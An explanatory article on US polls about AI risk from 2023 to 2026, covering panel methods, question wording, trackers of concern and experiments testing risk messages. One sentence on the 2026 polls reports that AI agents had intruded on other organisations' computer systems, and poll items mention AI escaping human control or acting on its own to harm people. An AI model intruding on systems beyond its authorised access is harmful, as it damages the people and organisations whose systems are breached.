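# Public opinion polls on AI risk as evidence of the effects of advocacy

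## Who polls the public about AI risk, and how much does the wording change the answers?

Public opinion polls on AI risk measure whether people think artificial intelligence could gravely harm humanity, or even cause its extinction, and what they think governments or companies should do about it. American pollsters asked such questions occasionally before 2023 and much more often from then on. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) counted about 28 good surveys on AI in the first nine months of that year. Over the same period, groups that fear the technology have tried to change minds and laws through advocacy, which here means open letters, advertising, books, videos, protests and lobbying. Observers disagree about whether polls can show that advocacy works. Some take high or rising concern as a sign that it does, while others attribute the concern to new products,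 accidents, layoffs and ordinary news coverage.

Polls are only partial evidence of the effects of advocacy. A single survey measures a level, the share of people who gave a certain answer in a certain week. To learn how opinion has changed, a pollster must repeat the same question with the same method. To attribute a change to a campaign, someone must also estimate what opinion would have been without it, and neither a high level nor a steep rise provides that estimate. Even the level is hard to measure, because many people have no settled view of AI and small changes to a question can change the answers substantially.

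### Panels, weights and margins

Most AI polls draw on an opt-in panel, a pool of volunteers who take online surveys, usually for small payments. The more expensive alternative is a probability panel. The pollster recruits its members offline by random selection, and they answer questionnaires online from time to time (Pew Research Center, 2018). In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) examined how 112 studies of AI opinion recruited respondents. Only 18% used probability samples, and 43% recruited online with no quotas or adjustments.

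The type of panel affects a poll's accuracy. In the summer of 2021, Pew Research Center gave the same questionnaire to three opt-in and three probability-based panels, 29,937 adults in total, and reported the result in *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels*. Part of the error comes from respondents who click through without answering sincerely. In December 2023, a poll by The Economist and YouGov appeared to show that one in five young Americans thought the Holocaust was a myth, a result that was almost certainly wrong, according to Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024). Such respondents most distort estimates of rare and extreme beliefs, since a few careless clicks can double the measured share.

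Pollsters correct a lopsided sample by weighting it, which means counting some respondents for more and others for less until the sample matches the population on traits such as age, sex, education and past vote. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of 1,128 adult citizens, the weights ran from 0.05 to 5.1, so one person counted as about five and another as a twentieth. Weighting like this widens the margin of error. For a simple random sample, the margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share who gave a particular answer and n is the number of respondents. With p at one half and n at 1,128, that gives ±2.9 points, but YouGov put the margin at ±3.8 after adjusting for its weights.

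The formula for a margin of sampling error assumes random selection, which opt-in panels lack. Langer (2026), a pollster, reminded a conference of the American Association for Public Opinion Research that the association calls such margins "misleading" for opt-in samples. The margins published with AI polls are best read as the minimum error to expect.

### The pollsters and their interests

YouGov, a commercial firm with a large opt-in panel, polls for newspapers, broadcasters and campaigners. Rethink Priorities is a non-profit research group close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and considers AI one of the gravest dangers. Rethink Priorities recruits respondents through Prolific, an opt-in pool, and uses a statistical model to adjust their answers to represent the adult population.

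The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) said in its launch announcement, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, that the field lacked an organisation to "both gauge and shape public opinion", and promised to use polling to press lawmakers to act. It hired YouGov for its 2023 survey, but by June 2026 it was designing and running its own surveys. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for a pause in AI development, commissioned a survey from the firm Bryson Gillette in 2025.

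AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a running catalogue, labels AIPI a pro-caution advocacy organisation. It warns that Rethink Priorities may also have an agenda and may decide whether to release a survey based on the results. Scrutinising question wording cannot rule out such selective release. Pew, Gallup and Quinnipiac University have no comparable stake in AI policy.

### The pause questions of 2023

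In the spring of 2023 an open letter called on AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. On 3 April, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults about the idea. It first told them that "more than 1,000 technology leaders" had signed the letter and quoted the signatories' fear of "profound risks to society and humanity". It then asked whether they would "support or oppose a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". The question didn't mention anyone who disagreed with the letter, and 69% of respondents supported a pause while 13% opposed it.

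After some public criticism, YouGov polled 1,000 citizens a few days later, randomly assigning each to one of three versions: the original, a question with no preamble, and one that added the critics' view that the letter exaggerated the risks and threatened useful research. On 14 April, Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 adults, using a preamble that said only that "some" technology leaders had signed and gave the contrary view of other technology leaders. It also offered a neutral answer (Elsey and Moss, 2023, *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*). In July, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), through YouGov, asked 1,001 voters about a stronger measure, "a legally enforced pause on advanced artificial intelligence research". AIPI reported about half in favour and a quarter against; the exact figures below come from AI Impacts' catalogue. The last column excludes respondents who were neutral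 or unsure.

| Poll, 2023 | Form of the question | Support | Oppose | Support among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 3 April | Cites the letter's signatories only | 69% | 13% | 84% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | Same words | 61% | 19% | 76% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | No preamble | 57% | 22% | 72% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | Signatories and critics | 60% | 20% | 75% |
| Elsey and Moss, 14 April | "Some" leaders against other leaders, neutral option | 51% | 25% | 67% |
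| AI Policy Institute, 18–21 July | Legally enforced pause | 49% | 25% | 66% |

YouGov concluded that wording had little effect, at least among the versions it tried. But it gave each version to only about 330 people, so it could easily have missed a true difference of seven or eight points.

The neutral option explains at most part of the lower figure at Rethink Priorities, since 24% took no side there, against 20% or 21% in YouGov's second poll. Elsey and Moss attribute the gap to their more neutral framing, which seems plausible. YouGov's balanced version set unnamed critics against a thousand industry leaders, whereas theirs cited leaders on both sides. The different panel may also have contributed.

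Support was eight points lower in the second of two YouGov polls that used the same wording about a week apart. On a trend line this would look like a collapse in support, but the polls differed in other ways. The second covered citizens instead of all adults, asked other questions first, and came a little longer after the publicity around the letter. It also had a larger sampling error.

AIPI's July survey shows the effect of wording within a single sample of 1,001 voters, polled over four days. According to the toplines that AI Impacts copied out, 82% chose going "slowly and deliberately" over speeding up, after reading brief arguments; 72% preferred slowing development to speeding it up; 62% agreed that it would be good if AI progress stopped or slowed significantly; and 49% backed the enforced pause. The institute's release gave its headline result as 72% for slowing down against 8% for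 speeding up, but it appears to have combined figures from two questions. In the toplines, the 72% is paired with 12%, and the 8% with the 82%.

Offering a middle option also changes the answers. In March 2023, Public First, a British polling and policy firm, let Americans choose for AI development to continue at around the same pace, and 39% did, while 33% wanted to slow down and 11% to accelerate. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* describes another survey that year in which 49% said AI development was too fast and 30% were content with its speed.

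YouGov asked how concerned people were "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. David Moss and Jamie Elsey object that the question mixes how likely people think the outcome is, how bad they think it would be, and how anxious they feel. Someone who thinks AI is very unlikely to cause extinction can still sincerely call the possibility very concerning. When Elsey and Moss asked only about likelihood, 9% thought extinction by AI was at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22% within fifty.

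YouGov's follow-up gives the objection some support. It found that 43% of respondents were concerned about human extinction in general, but 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity, even though anyone worried about a particular cause should also be worried about the general outcome. Naming a cause seems to produce concern. However, the figure for AI stayed at 46% when YouGov reordered the survey, dropped the alarming preamble, and let people say that extinction by AI was impossible. The question gives repeatable results, though it is unclear exactly what it measures.

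### A ban that wins and loses

The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll shows most clearly how much an answer depends on the alternative offered. The institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June through opt-in panels supplied by Cint, and weighted the sample by gender, race, education, age and 2024 vote. It reports a margin of error of ±4.2 points. The main items were forced choices, which make respondents pick between two stated positions. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), published by the institute, sets out three approaches to the most advanced AI.

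Under "no regulation", responsibility for illegal activity would fall entirely on users. Under mandatory standards, companies would have to build in safeguards, including ones to stop AI from helping to make bioweapons or escaping human control. Under the ban, nobody could build systems more powerful than today's until research had proved them safe. The institute then matched them in pairs:

- Ban against no regulation: 63% to 17%, with 20% unsure.
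- Ban against mandatory standards: 21% to 66%, with 13% unsure.
- Mandatory standards against no regulation: 78% to 8%, with 14% unsure.

The ban was the same in both pairs, but it lost two thirds of its support in the second. The simplest explanation is that most voters rank standards first, the ban second and no regulation last. They would choose the ban when the only alternative is no regulation, but switch to standards when those are offered. People who prefer a ban to both alternatives would have chosen it each time, so they cannot be much more than a fifth of the sample, apart from any among the unsure.

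Answers about local data centres followed the same pattern, but less strongly. When the alternative to a ban was allowing centres with no AI-specific rules, 57% chose the ban and 21% chose to allow them. When the alternative was allowing centres with safety rules, transparency requirements and job protections such as retraining, only 38% chose the same ban and 47% chose the regulated option.

A newspaper could therefore cite the same survey for "most voters want a ban on more powerful AI" or "voters reject a ban three to one". Each headline is true of one pairing but misleading about opinion as a whole. AIPI reasonably reads the 63% as a refusal of the unregulated option more than a call for prohibition. But its choice of descriptions still matters, because the standards option named vivid dangers and promised to prevent them, which is much more attractive than "regulation" in the abstract.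 When the same voters were asked whether they agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show control over it, 82% agreed. That proposal is close in substance to the temporary ban, but it was not paired with a rival policy.

The Future of Life Institute's survey raises another problem, because it briefed respondents before asking their opinions. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports the survey's interviews with 2,000 adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI", which said that many researchers think it could follow within months or even weeks of expert-level AI. They were also told that supporters promise enormous benefits and critics warn of extreme risks, and they rated lists of both. The briefing was fairly even-handed, but few members of the public have had one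 like it, so the answers show what people think after being briefed.

Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) puts 64% behind an immediate pause until developers prove the technology safe, 73% behind slow and heavily regulated development, and only 5% behind developing it as quickly as possible. A separate 64% thought that superhuman AI should wait for proof of safety or never come at all. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* splits that figure into 30% for never and 34% for waiting, and notes that the institute released the poll alongside a campaign statement. (The institute also funds Transformer's publisher.)

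Because respondents rated each policy separately, they could also endorse policies that contradict each other. Among people who work in AI or machine learning, 52% supported unrestricted development, but heavily regulated development was the most popular approach, so some of them must have supported both.

### Agreement and salience

Most people may endorse an opinion when a pollster presents it even if the issue has almost no salience, meaning they hardly think about it unprompted. In early June 2023, Rethink Priorities showed 2,407 adults a statement from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. An estimated 59% agreed and 26% disagreed. But in Rethink Priorities' April poll, only about 4% picked AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, while 42% picked nuclear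 war.

The two results are compatible, because people can want a risk taken seriously and still think other risks are larger. Rethink Priorities later asked a new sample to explain their answers. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that the most common reason for disagreeing was that other things mattered more, which 36% of those who disagreed mentioned. Climate change came up especially often.

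Picking a cause from a list is still a prompted answer, so it measures relative importance better than salience. Questions about daily worry come closer to measuring salience. In April 2023, 72% of respondents worried about AI's negative effects only a little or not at all, and 68% did in June. The most direct measure is Gallup's open question about the country's most important problem. AI Impacts notes that fewer than 1% named AI in 2023. Such opinions may also have little effect on behaviour. Dreksler and colleagues caution that stated attitudes are a poor guide to whether those attitudes will affect people's political behaviour, and Rethink Priorities warned that agreement with the CAIS statement might not lead to support for any actual policy.

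Later YouGov results are easy to mistake for updates of these figures. In August 2025, 16% of citizens chose robots or AI as a likely cause of human extinction, behind nuclear war (55%), climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%) and an asteroid (22%). This is not a fourfold rise from the 4% in 2023, because YouGov let people choose up to three causes and Rethink Priorities allowed only one. In a survey that ran from 18 February to 1 March 2026, 41% told YouGov they were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. Respondents might have been thinking of hydrogen bombs, so this figure cannot be added to a series about AI.

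### Five polls from 2026

The best evidence from pollsters who aren't campaigning on AI is about the pace of AI development. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collected five national polls from that year, in which between 55% and 77% of respondents said that AI was moving too fast or that companies should slow down or stop.

| Poll, 2026 | Sample | What it asked about | Too fast, slow down or stop | Other answers |
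|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | What companies should do "until their safety can be evaluated" | 77% (30% stop, 47% slow down) | 14% current pace, 5% faster |
| Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | Whether AI is advancing too quickly or too slowly | 71% | 21% about right, 1% too slowly |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Whether AI in the US is developing too fast | 64% | 27% about right, 8% not fast enough |
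| Fox News, 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | Whether the use of AI is moving too quickly | 59% | 33% about right, 6% too slowly |
| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | What companies should do about the speed of research | 55% (12% stop, 43% slow down) | 37% current pace, 7% faster |

Less than two weeks apart, Quinnipiac and CBS both asked what companies should do, and their results differed by 22 points. Quinnipiac referred to "powerful AI systems" and tied the slowdown to a safety evaluation, which gives people a reason to want a slowdown and a point at which it would end. CBS asked only about speed. The samples and methods also differ, so wording may not explain the whole gap, but a trend assembled from polls like these could rise or fall by 20 points without anyone changing their mind. Four of the five polls also date from September and October, after AI agents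 had intruded on other organisations' computer systems, and may reflect unusually high worry at the time.

Leading questions from advocacy groups do not explain the whole pattern of results. Critics say these groups lead respondents by describing dangers first and offering flattering versions of the policy they favour. The criticism has some force against particular questions, and the groups invite it by releasing polls with campaign material. But of the six pause results from 2023 compared above, the highest came from a commercial firm that used a one-sided preamble. Rethink Priorities, which has more sympathy for the cause, got a result 18 points lower, because it took more care over balance or drew a different sample. Commercial pollsters still write such preambles. In the summer of 2025, Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reported 67% in favour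 after telling people that "some experts" had proposed the idea. AIPI says that YouGov repeated a set of its questions in 2023 with closely similar results, which supports the reliability of AIPI's panel but does not show that the wording was neutral.

Independent pollsters do find majorities for caution. Besides the five polls on speed, a 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania found that majorities across the political spectrum thought government had done too little about AI. Support for slowing down differed more by party. In the CBS poll, 41% of Republicans wanted companies to slow or stop, compared with 68% of Democrats. When respondents could choose between slowing and stopping, most of those who wanted either chose slowing. Stopping was the choice of 30% of Quinnipiac's respondents and 12% of CBS's.

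## How has opinion on AI risk moved since 2023?

Americans are warier of AI than they were in late 2022, but the change came in bursts, and some groups' views barely changed. Nationally, the share who fear that AI could end the human race was almost the same in spring 2026 as in April 2023. Views among liberals and young adults have shifted much more than in the country as a whole. Only trackers, which are series of polls that repeat the same question with the same method, can measure these changes.

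Four pollsters have asked Americans the same questions about AI for long enough to be useful. The most relevant question, which YouGov (2026) repeated in the spring, is how concerned people are about AI ending the human race. Extinction concern is the share who are very or somewhat concerned. YouGov also asks whether AI's effects on society will be positive or negative. Pew Research Center (2026) asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports how many people think AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of each. Quinnipiac University (2026) asks about harm and good in people's day-to-day lives, with no middle option.

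| Tracker | Answer counted | Readings, with field dates and sample sizes where published together |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% (3 April 2023, 20,810); 46% (7–11 April 2023, 1,000); 37% (5–7 March 2025, 1,132); 43% (27–30 June 2025, 1,112); 45% (31 March–2 April 2026, 1,099) |
| YouGov | AI's effects on society will be negative | 34% (December 2024); 40% (March 2025); 41% (April 2025); 47% (June 2025); 46% (31 March–2 April 2026) |
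| Pew Research Center | More concerned than excited | 38% (12–18 December 2022); 52% (31 July–6 August 2023); 51% (12–18 August 2024); 50% (9–15 June 2025); 52% (22–28 June 2026, 3,488) |
| Gallup | AI does more harm than good | 40% (2023); 31% (2025); 39% (2026) |
| Quinnipiac University | AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 44% (released 16 April 2025); 55% (19–23 March 2026, 1,397); 53% (24–27 September 2026, 1,202) |

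### Extinction concern fell, then recovered

Both of YouGov's April 2023 polls found that 46% of respondents were concerned about AI causing human extinction. Almost two years later, YouGov (2025) found 37% (14% very concerned and 23% somewhat concerned). It had risen to 43% by the end of June 2025, according to YouGov (2025), and was 45% in spring 2026.

Each of the later surveys has a margin of error of about 3.8 points, so the margin on the difference between two of them is √(3.8² + 3.8²), or about 5.4 points. The six-point rise between March and June 2025 only just exceeds that. The eight-point rise from March 2025 to spring 2026 is less likely to be due to sampling error. The one-point difference between April 2023 and spring 2026 is not evidence of change.

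The trend depends on the starting date. Fear of extinction rose by a fifth in the 13 months from March 2025, but by the end of that period it was only back at its April 2023 level. The series has no reading between April 2023 and March 2025, so it is unclear whether concern fell gradually, fell suddenly, or was unusually low in one survey.

The question also changed position in the questionnaire. In March 2025 it followed items on specific harms and job losses. In 2026 it followed questions about conscious AI, chatbots that encourage self-harm and military decisions to kill, which might have put people in a darker mood. But the figure did not change when YouGov reordered its questions in 2023, so question order probably has little effect.

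In the same surveys, the share who felt "concerned" about advances in AI stayed at 47% between March 2025 and spring 2026, and the share who felt "scared" went from 22% to 23%. The share who thought AI already was, or was at least somewhat likely to become, more intelligent than people fell from 60% to 54%. Extinction concern therefore recovered without any increase in the belief that AI will surpass human intelligence.

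Worry grew most about particular harms. The share of people who were very concerned rose from 47% to 57% for a decline of human oversight in decision-making, and from 33% to 43% for AI making mental health problems worse. It fell from 48% to 45% for the replacement of human jobs. In 2026 each respondent saw only ten of the harms, chosen at random, so these figures are less precise than the national totals. Support for "much more" regulation rose from 41% to 48%. The share of people using AI at least weekly also rose, from 28% to 37% in 2026.

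### Worry in daily life

Rethink Priorities has tracked something closer to everyday anxiety by asking Americans how much they worry about AI's negative effects. In April and June 2023, about seven in ten worried little or not at all. It asked again in mid-2024 and early 2025.

To compare the waves, Rethink Priorities used the "probability of superiority". Imagine drawing one person at random from the 2025 poll and another from an earlier one. The probability of superiority is the chance that the 2025 person is the more worried of the two, with ties counted as half:

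P(2025 person more worried) + ½ × P(both equally worried)

A value of .50 means that neither group tends to be more worried, and 1.00 would mean that everyone polled in 2025 was more worried than everyone in the earlier poll. The values were .59 and .57 against the two 2023 polls and .51 against the 2024 poll.

These numbers make the changes look smaller than they are. If the question had only two answers, "worried" and "not worried", the probability of superiority would equal one half plus half the rise in the share who were worried. A value of .59 would then mean a rise of 18 percentage points, .57 a rise of 14, and .51 a rise of 2. The conversion is only rough when there are more than two answers. Worry rose noticeably between 2023 and mid-2024 and then almost stopped rising.

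### When did the change happen?

Pew's tracker shows a single jump in concern about AI, between December 2022 and August 2023, when the share of respondents who were more concerned than excited rose from 38% to 52%. It has stayed within two points of 52% since. Most of the new concern came from people who had been in the middle. The share who felt both equally fell from 46% to 36%, while the share who were mainly excited fell from 15% to 10%. Pew also found 37% more concerned than excited in November 2021, but its question then was about "artificial intelligence computer programs", so that result is not strictly part of the series.

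In Gallup's polls, the share who saw more harm than good in AI fell nine points from 2023 to 2025, then rose eight points in 2026. Concern about extinction in YouGov's polls also fell and recovered, but most of that recovery had happened by June 2025. Quinnipiac, which started later, found an 11-point rise between April 2025 and March 2026.

The trackers' results differ most for 2023 to 2025, when Gallup and YouGov recorded falls, Pew recorded no meaningful change, and Rethink Priorities recorded a rise. They differ again for the following year, when Gallup and Quinnipiac found clear increases and Pew found a two-point increase, which is within sampling error.

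Some of this must come from what each question measures. Pew asks about the balance of people's feelings, so someone who was mildly more concerned than excited in 2023 and is deeply alarmed today would give the same answer both times. Pew's tracker could therefore stay flat while concern deepened. Gallup's respondents can choose "equal amounts", as 52% did in 2026, which is one reason its share for "more harm" is so far below Quinnipiac's. Rethink Priorities asks how much people worry, and a person can come to worry more often without changing their mind about whether AI is good for society.

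Sampling noise probably accounts for some of the rest. YouGov's questions to workers show how erratic a tracker can be. The share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their own industry was 48% in August 2024, 31% in June 2025 and 41% in spring 2026. Yet the share who were concerned about losing their own job, hours or pay stayed between 34% and 36% in five readings from July 2023 to spring 2026. It is unlikely that expectations about whole industries really fell and rose so sharply while personal worries barely changed. Quinnipiac's comparable question did show a late rise. The share of employed people concerned that AI might make their job obsolete was 24% in May 2023, 21% in April 2025 and 30% in March 2026.

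A cautious reading of these polls is that opinion of AI worsened sharply in the first half of 2023, by Pew's measure, and again at some point between early 2025 and spring 2026, by most of the other trackers. The trend between those periods is unclear, and no tracker shows concern rising steadily throughout.

### Liberals and young adults

A large change in who is worried doesn't show up in national totals. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned that AI would end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% by September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. The gap between the two groups grew from 3 points to 17.

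A YouGov survey of the usual size includes perhaps 300 liberals, which gives a margin of error of roughly seven points for that group. The 19-point rise among liberals is well outside that margin. It is less certain that conservatives' views held steady, since the true change could be several points in either direction despite the one-point difference measured. It is also unclear whether the September interviews took place before or after 8 September, early in a month of prominent warnings about AI, so the poll does not cleanly measure opinion either before or after those warnings.

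A 19-point rise among liberals would lift the national figure by about five points if liberals are about a quarter of the population and everyone else is unchanged. But the national figure was no higher in spring 2026 than in April 2023. Either much of the liberal rise came after spring 2026, or people who are neither liberal nor conservative became less concerned between those dates.

YouGov's question about society gives only weak evidence of an earlier split between the parties. Between March 2025 and spring 2026, the share who expected negative effects rose from 41% to 51% among Democrats and from 39% to 41% among Republicans. However, among people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, it rose only from 49% to 50%. Because people can change their party but not their past vote, part of the Democratic rise may reflect a change in who calls themselves a Democrat. Each of these groups had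 fewer than 500 people, so chance may also explain some of the rise.

The reversal also appeared in the parties' confidence in AI to act in the public interest. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that the share of Democrats with such confidence fell from 56% in late 2024 to 44% by August 2026, while the share of Republicans rose from 45% to 56%. Overall confidence remained at 46%, so the total does not show this shift. The parties still agreed fairly closely on policy, with 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans in favour of strict regulation.

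Several pollsters agree that opinion also divides by age. Gallup found that 30% of adults under 30 saw more harm than good in AI in 2023, 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. Young adults were therefore already becoming more negative while the national figure was still below its 2023 level. In YouGov's surveys, the share of under-30s who expected AI to harm society rose from 26% in March 2025 to 44% in spring 2026. Among people aged 65 and over, it fell from 54% to 44%, so a gap of 28 points closed in a year. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, also found that young people's concern had continued to rise.

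Many young adults were already worried about catastrophe in April 2023, when 60% of under-30s were concerned about AI ending humanity, twice the share among people aged 65 and over. Yet in early 2025, young adults were less likely than older people to think AI was bad for society. Their view of AI's ordinary effects has changed the most.

### The polls of autumn 2026

Pollsters were unusually busy in September 2026, and some headlines implied a surge of fear. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, described a Politico poll in which most Americans thought AI could destroy humanity. The word "now" suggests a change, which a single poll can't measure. Two days earlier, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) had reported a similar result, as had The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*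 (2026), in which about two thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk. These articles may well describe the same poll, so counting headlines would exaggerate the evidence.

Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of people surveyed on 24–27 September were concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival, 38% of them very and 35% somewhat. This is 28 points above YouGov's 45% from the spring, but the difference can't be read as a rise of that size because the polls differed in wording and method. To "potentially threaten" survival is a much weaker claim than to cause the end of the human race, which was YouGov's wording. YouGov also let people say they were not sure, and 18% did, whereas only about 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no opinion. Leaving out the undecided raises YouGov's figure to 54% and Quinnipiac's to 74%.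 The remaining 20-point gap could reflect wording, other differences in method and any real change in opinion.

Quinnipiac repeated one question across the whole period, and the results suggest little change in concern. EMARKETER's *US Consumers Are Generally Concerned and Not Very Excited About AI* (2026) records that 55% of respondents in Quinnipiac's March telephone survey, which used random dialling, expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. In late September, 53% did. This is weak evidence against a surge in fear, because people can become more afraid of a distant disaster without expecting more trouble from AI in their own daily lives. It is still a like-for-like comparison, unlike the 73% figure.

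YouGov's own reports describe a rise in concern. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers its Economist poll of 18–21 September, in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. This gap is consistent with the party split over extinction. YouGov also reported growing worry in Britain that month, in *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*. These reports are better evidence that concern rose in the autumn than any majority in a one-off poll.

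CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most respondents to the CBS poll of 16–18 September worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. That poll and the Economist/YouGov question of early October about the pace of AI are each best treated as a measure of opinion at a single point in time.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey is better suited to detecting change because it re-interviews the same people, which removes much of the noise that comes from drawing a fresh sample each time. The center first interviewed 1,330 citizens between 17 February and 20 March 2026. Of these, 42% expected AI's effects on the country over the next decade to be negative and 17% expected them to be positive. For the second wave, from 16 June to 19 July, the center interviewed 1,320 adults, 1,241 of whom had taken part in the first (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026).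 Both waves ended before September, so they would make a good baseline for judging the autumn. The autumn polls described here all finished by 5 October, too early to show whether any rise lasted.

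## Do messages about AI risk change minds in experiments?

A tracker can show when concern rose, but not whether a campaign raised it, because people who have seen a campaign usually differ from people who haven't. Someone who watches a long video about rogue AI was probably worried, or at least curious, beforehand. A message test can get around this by letting chance decide who sees the message. If the groups are large enough, they will start out about equally worried, educated and partisan, and they will have lived through the same news. The estimated effect is then a simple subtraction:

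average answer of people who saw the message − average answer of people who did not

A gap too large to be chance must come from the message or from something else about being in that group.

### Headlines about extinction

The largest of these experiments tested a common complaint, that talk of extinction distracts people from the harms AI already does. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) recruited 10,800 people through Prolific, the opt-in pool that Rethink Priorities also uses. They ran three studies between February and June 2024, the first and third in the United States and the second split equally between the US and the UK. One group read five headlines, with short lead texts, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control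 group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that they would differ in content but not in tone. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to select favorable results afterwards.

The table shows the effect of the extinction headlines compared with no headlines. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests.

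| What people rated | Study and scale | Effect | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Study 2, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
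| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm if it happened | Study 2, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made AI seem slightly more capable of catastrophe. The rise was 0.25 on a five-point scale, or about 6% of the scale's range. On the ten-point scale in the same study, the rise was about 3% of the range, which could easily be chance. The capability question was also confusing. Participants rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" a problem, and Hoes and Gilardi realised after the first study that people might be mixing up how likely a harm was with how bad it would be.

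They found no consistent sign of distraction. Respondents considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had read. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concludes that the distraction claim "simply is not true", which is stronger than the results allow. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. That difference fell just short of the usual threshold for significance, and the larger third study is the only good reason to discount it. An experiment on individual readers also can't show whether editors, funders or legislators with limited time neglect present harms when extinction dominates the debate.

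### Fear, hope and vivid stories

Reading five headlines is a weak treatment. For a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, Johanna Roniger instead randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of three whole articles or none. All three articles explained that advanced AI could lead to catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. The fear version covered only the risks, the hope version highlighted promising work to reduce them, and the mixed version moved from fear to hope.

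The fear article raised perceived risk the most. Among its readers, 9% rated the existential risk from AI at 7 on a scale from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high), compared with 2% of the control group. They were also a third as likely as the control group to choose 1. But readers found the fear article less credible, which offset some of its effect. It also increased support for a six-month pause the most. All three articles raised support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Support was highest among readers of the hope article, but the differences between the three articles were small enough to be due to chance.

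Roniger's explanation of these effects is less certain than the effects themselves. She randomized which article each person read, but not how afraid they felt or how credible they found it. A reader who already favoured regulation may have found the article more credible for that reason. She also used only one article per emotion, so any other difference between the three texts could explain the results. Roniger found it "hard to formulate solid recommendations" from the study and said she had tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

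Tabi Ward's honours thesis, described in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, avoided some of this problem by using several stories for each approach. Ward's team wrote about facial recognition errors, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and AI-designed chemical weapons, with one version of each story following a single victim and another giving statistics. Each of 1,794 people in the US, the UK and Australia read one story. Concern rose after all of them, but it rose more after the stories about a victim, which readers found more vivid. Campaigners who talk about extinction have no past victims to describe, but a hypothetical danger can be vivid too. The most compelling story in the set was an invented one about a person harmed by an AI-designed nerve agent.

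### Arguments and counterarguments

Arguments for worrying about AI seem to change people's minds very little. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (2024) describes four informal polls of about 570 people in total. Each person estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or lose most of its power, read one of eleven arguments, and then estimated it again. One of the eleven was a dummy that was introduced as an argument that AI might threaten humanity but was actually about AI's contribution to music production.

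In the main poll, of 500 people, the average estimate rose about 1.3 percentage points from 24%. About 20% of people (roughly 100) raised their estimate, 15% (75) lowered it and 65% didn't change it. If each person who changed their estimate were equally likely to raise or lower it, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time. The dummy argument was third worst at raising estimates, ahead of two real arguments, and people rated it the third most compelling of all. So some of the changes in these polls have little to do with what the arguments said.

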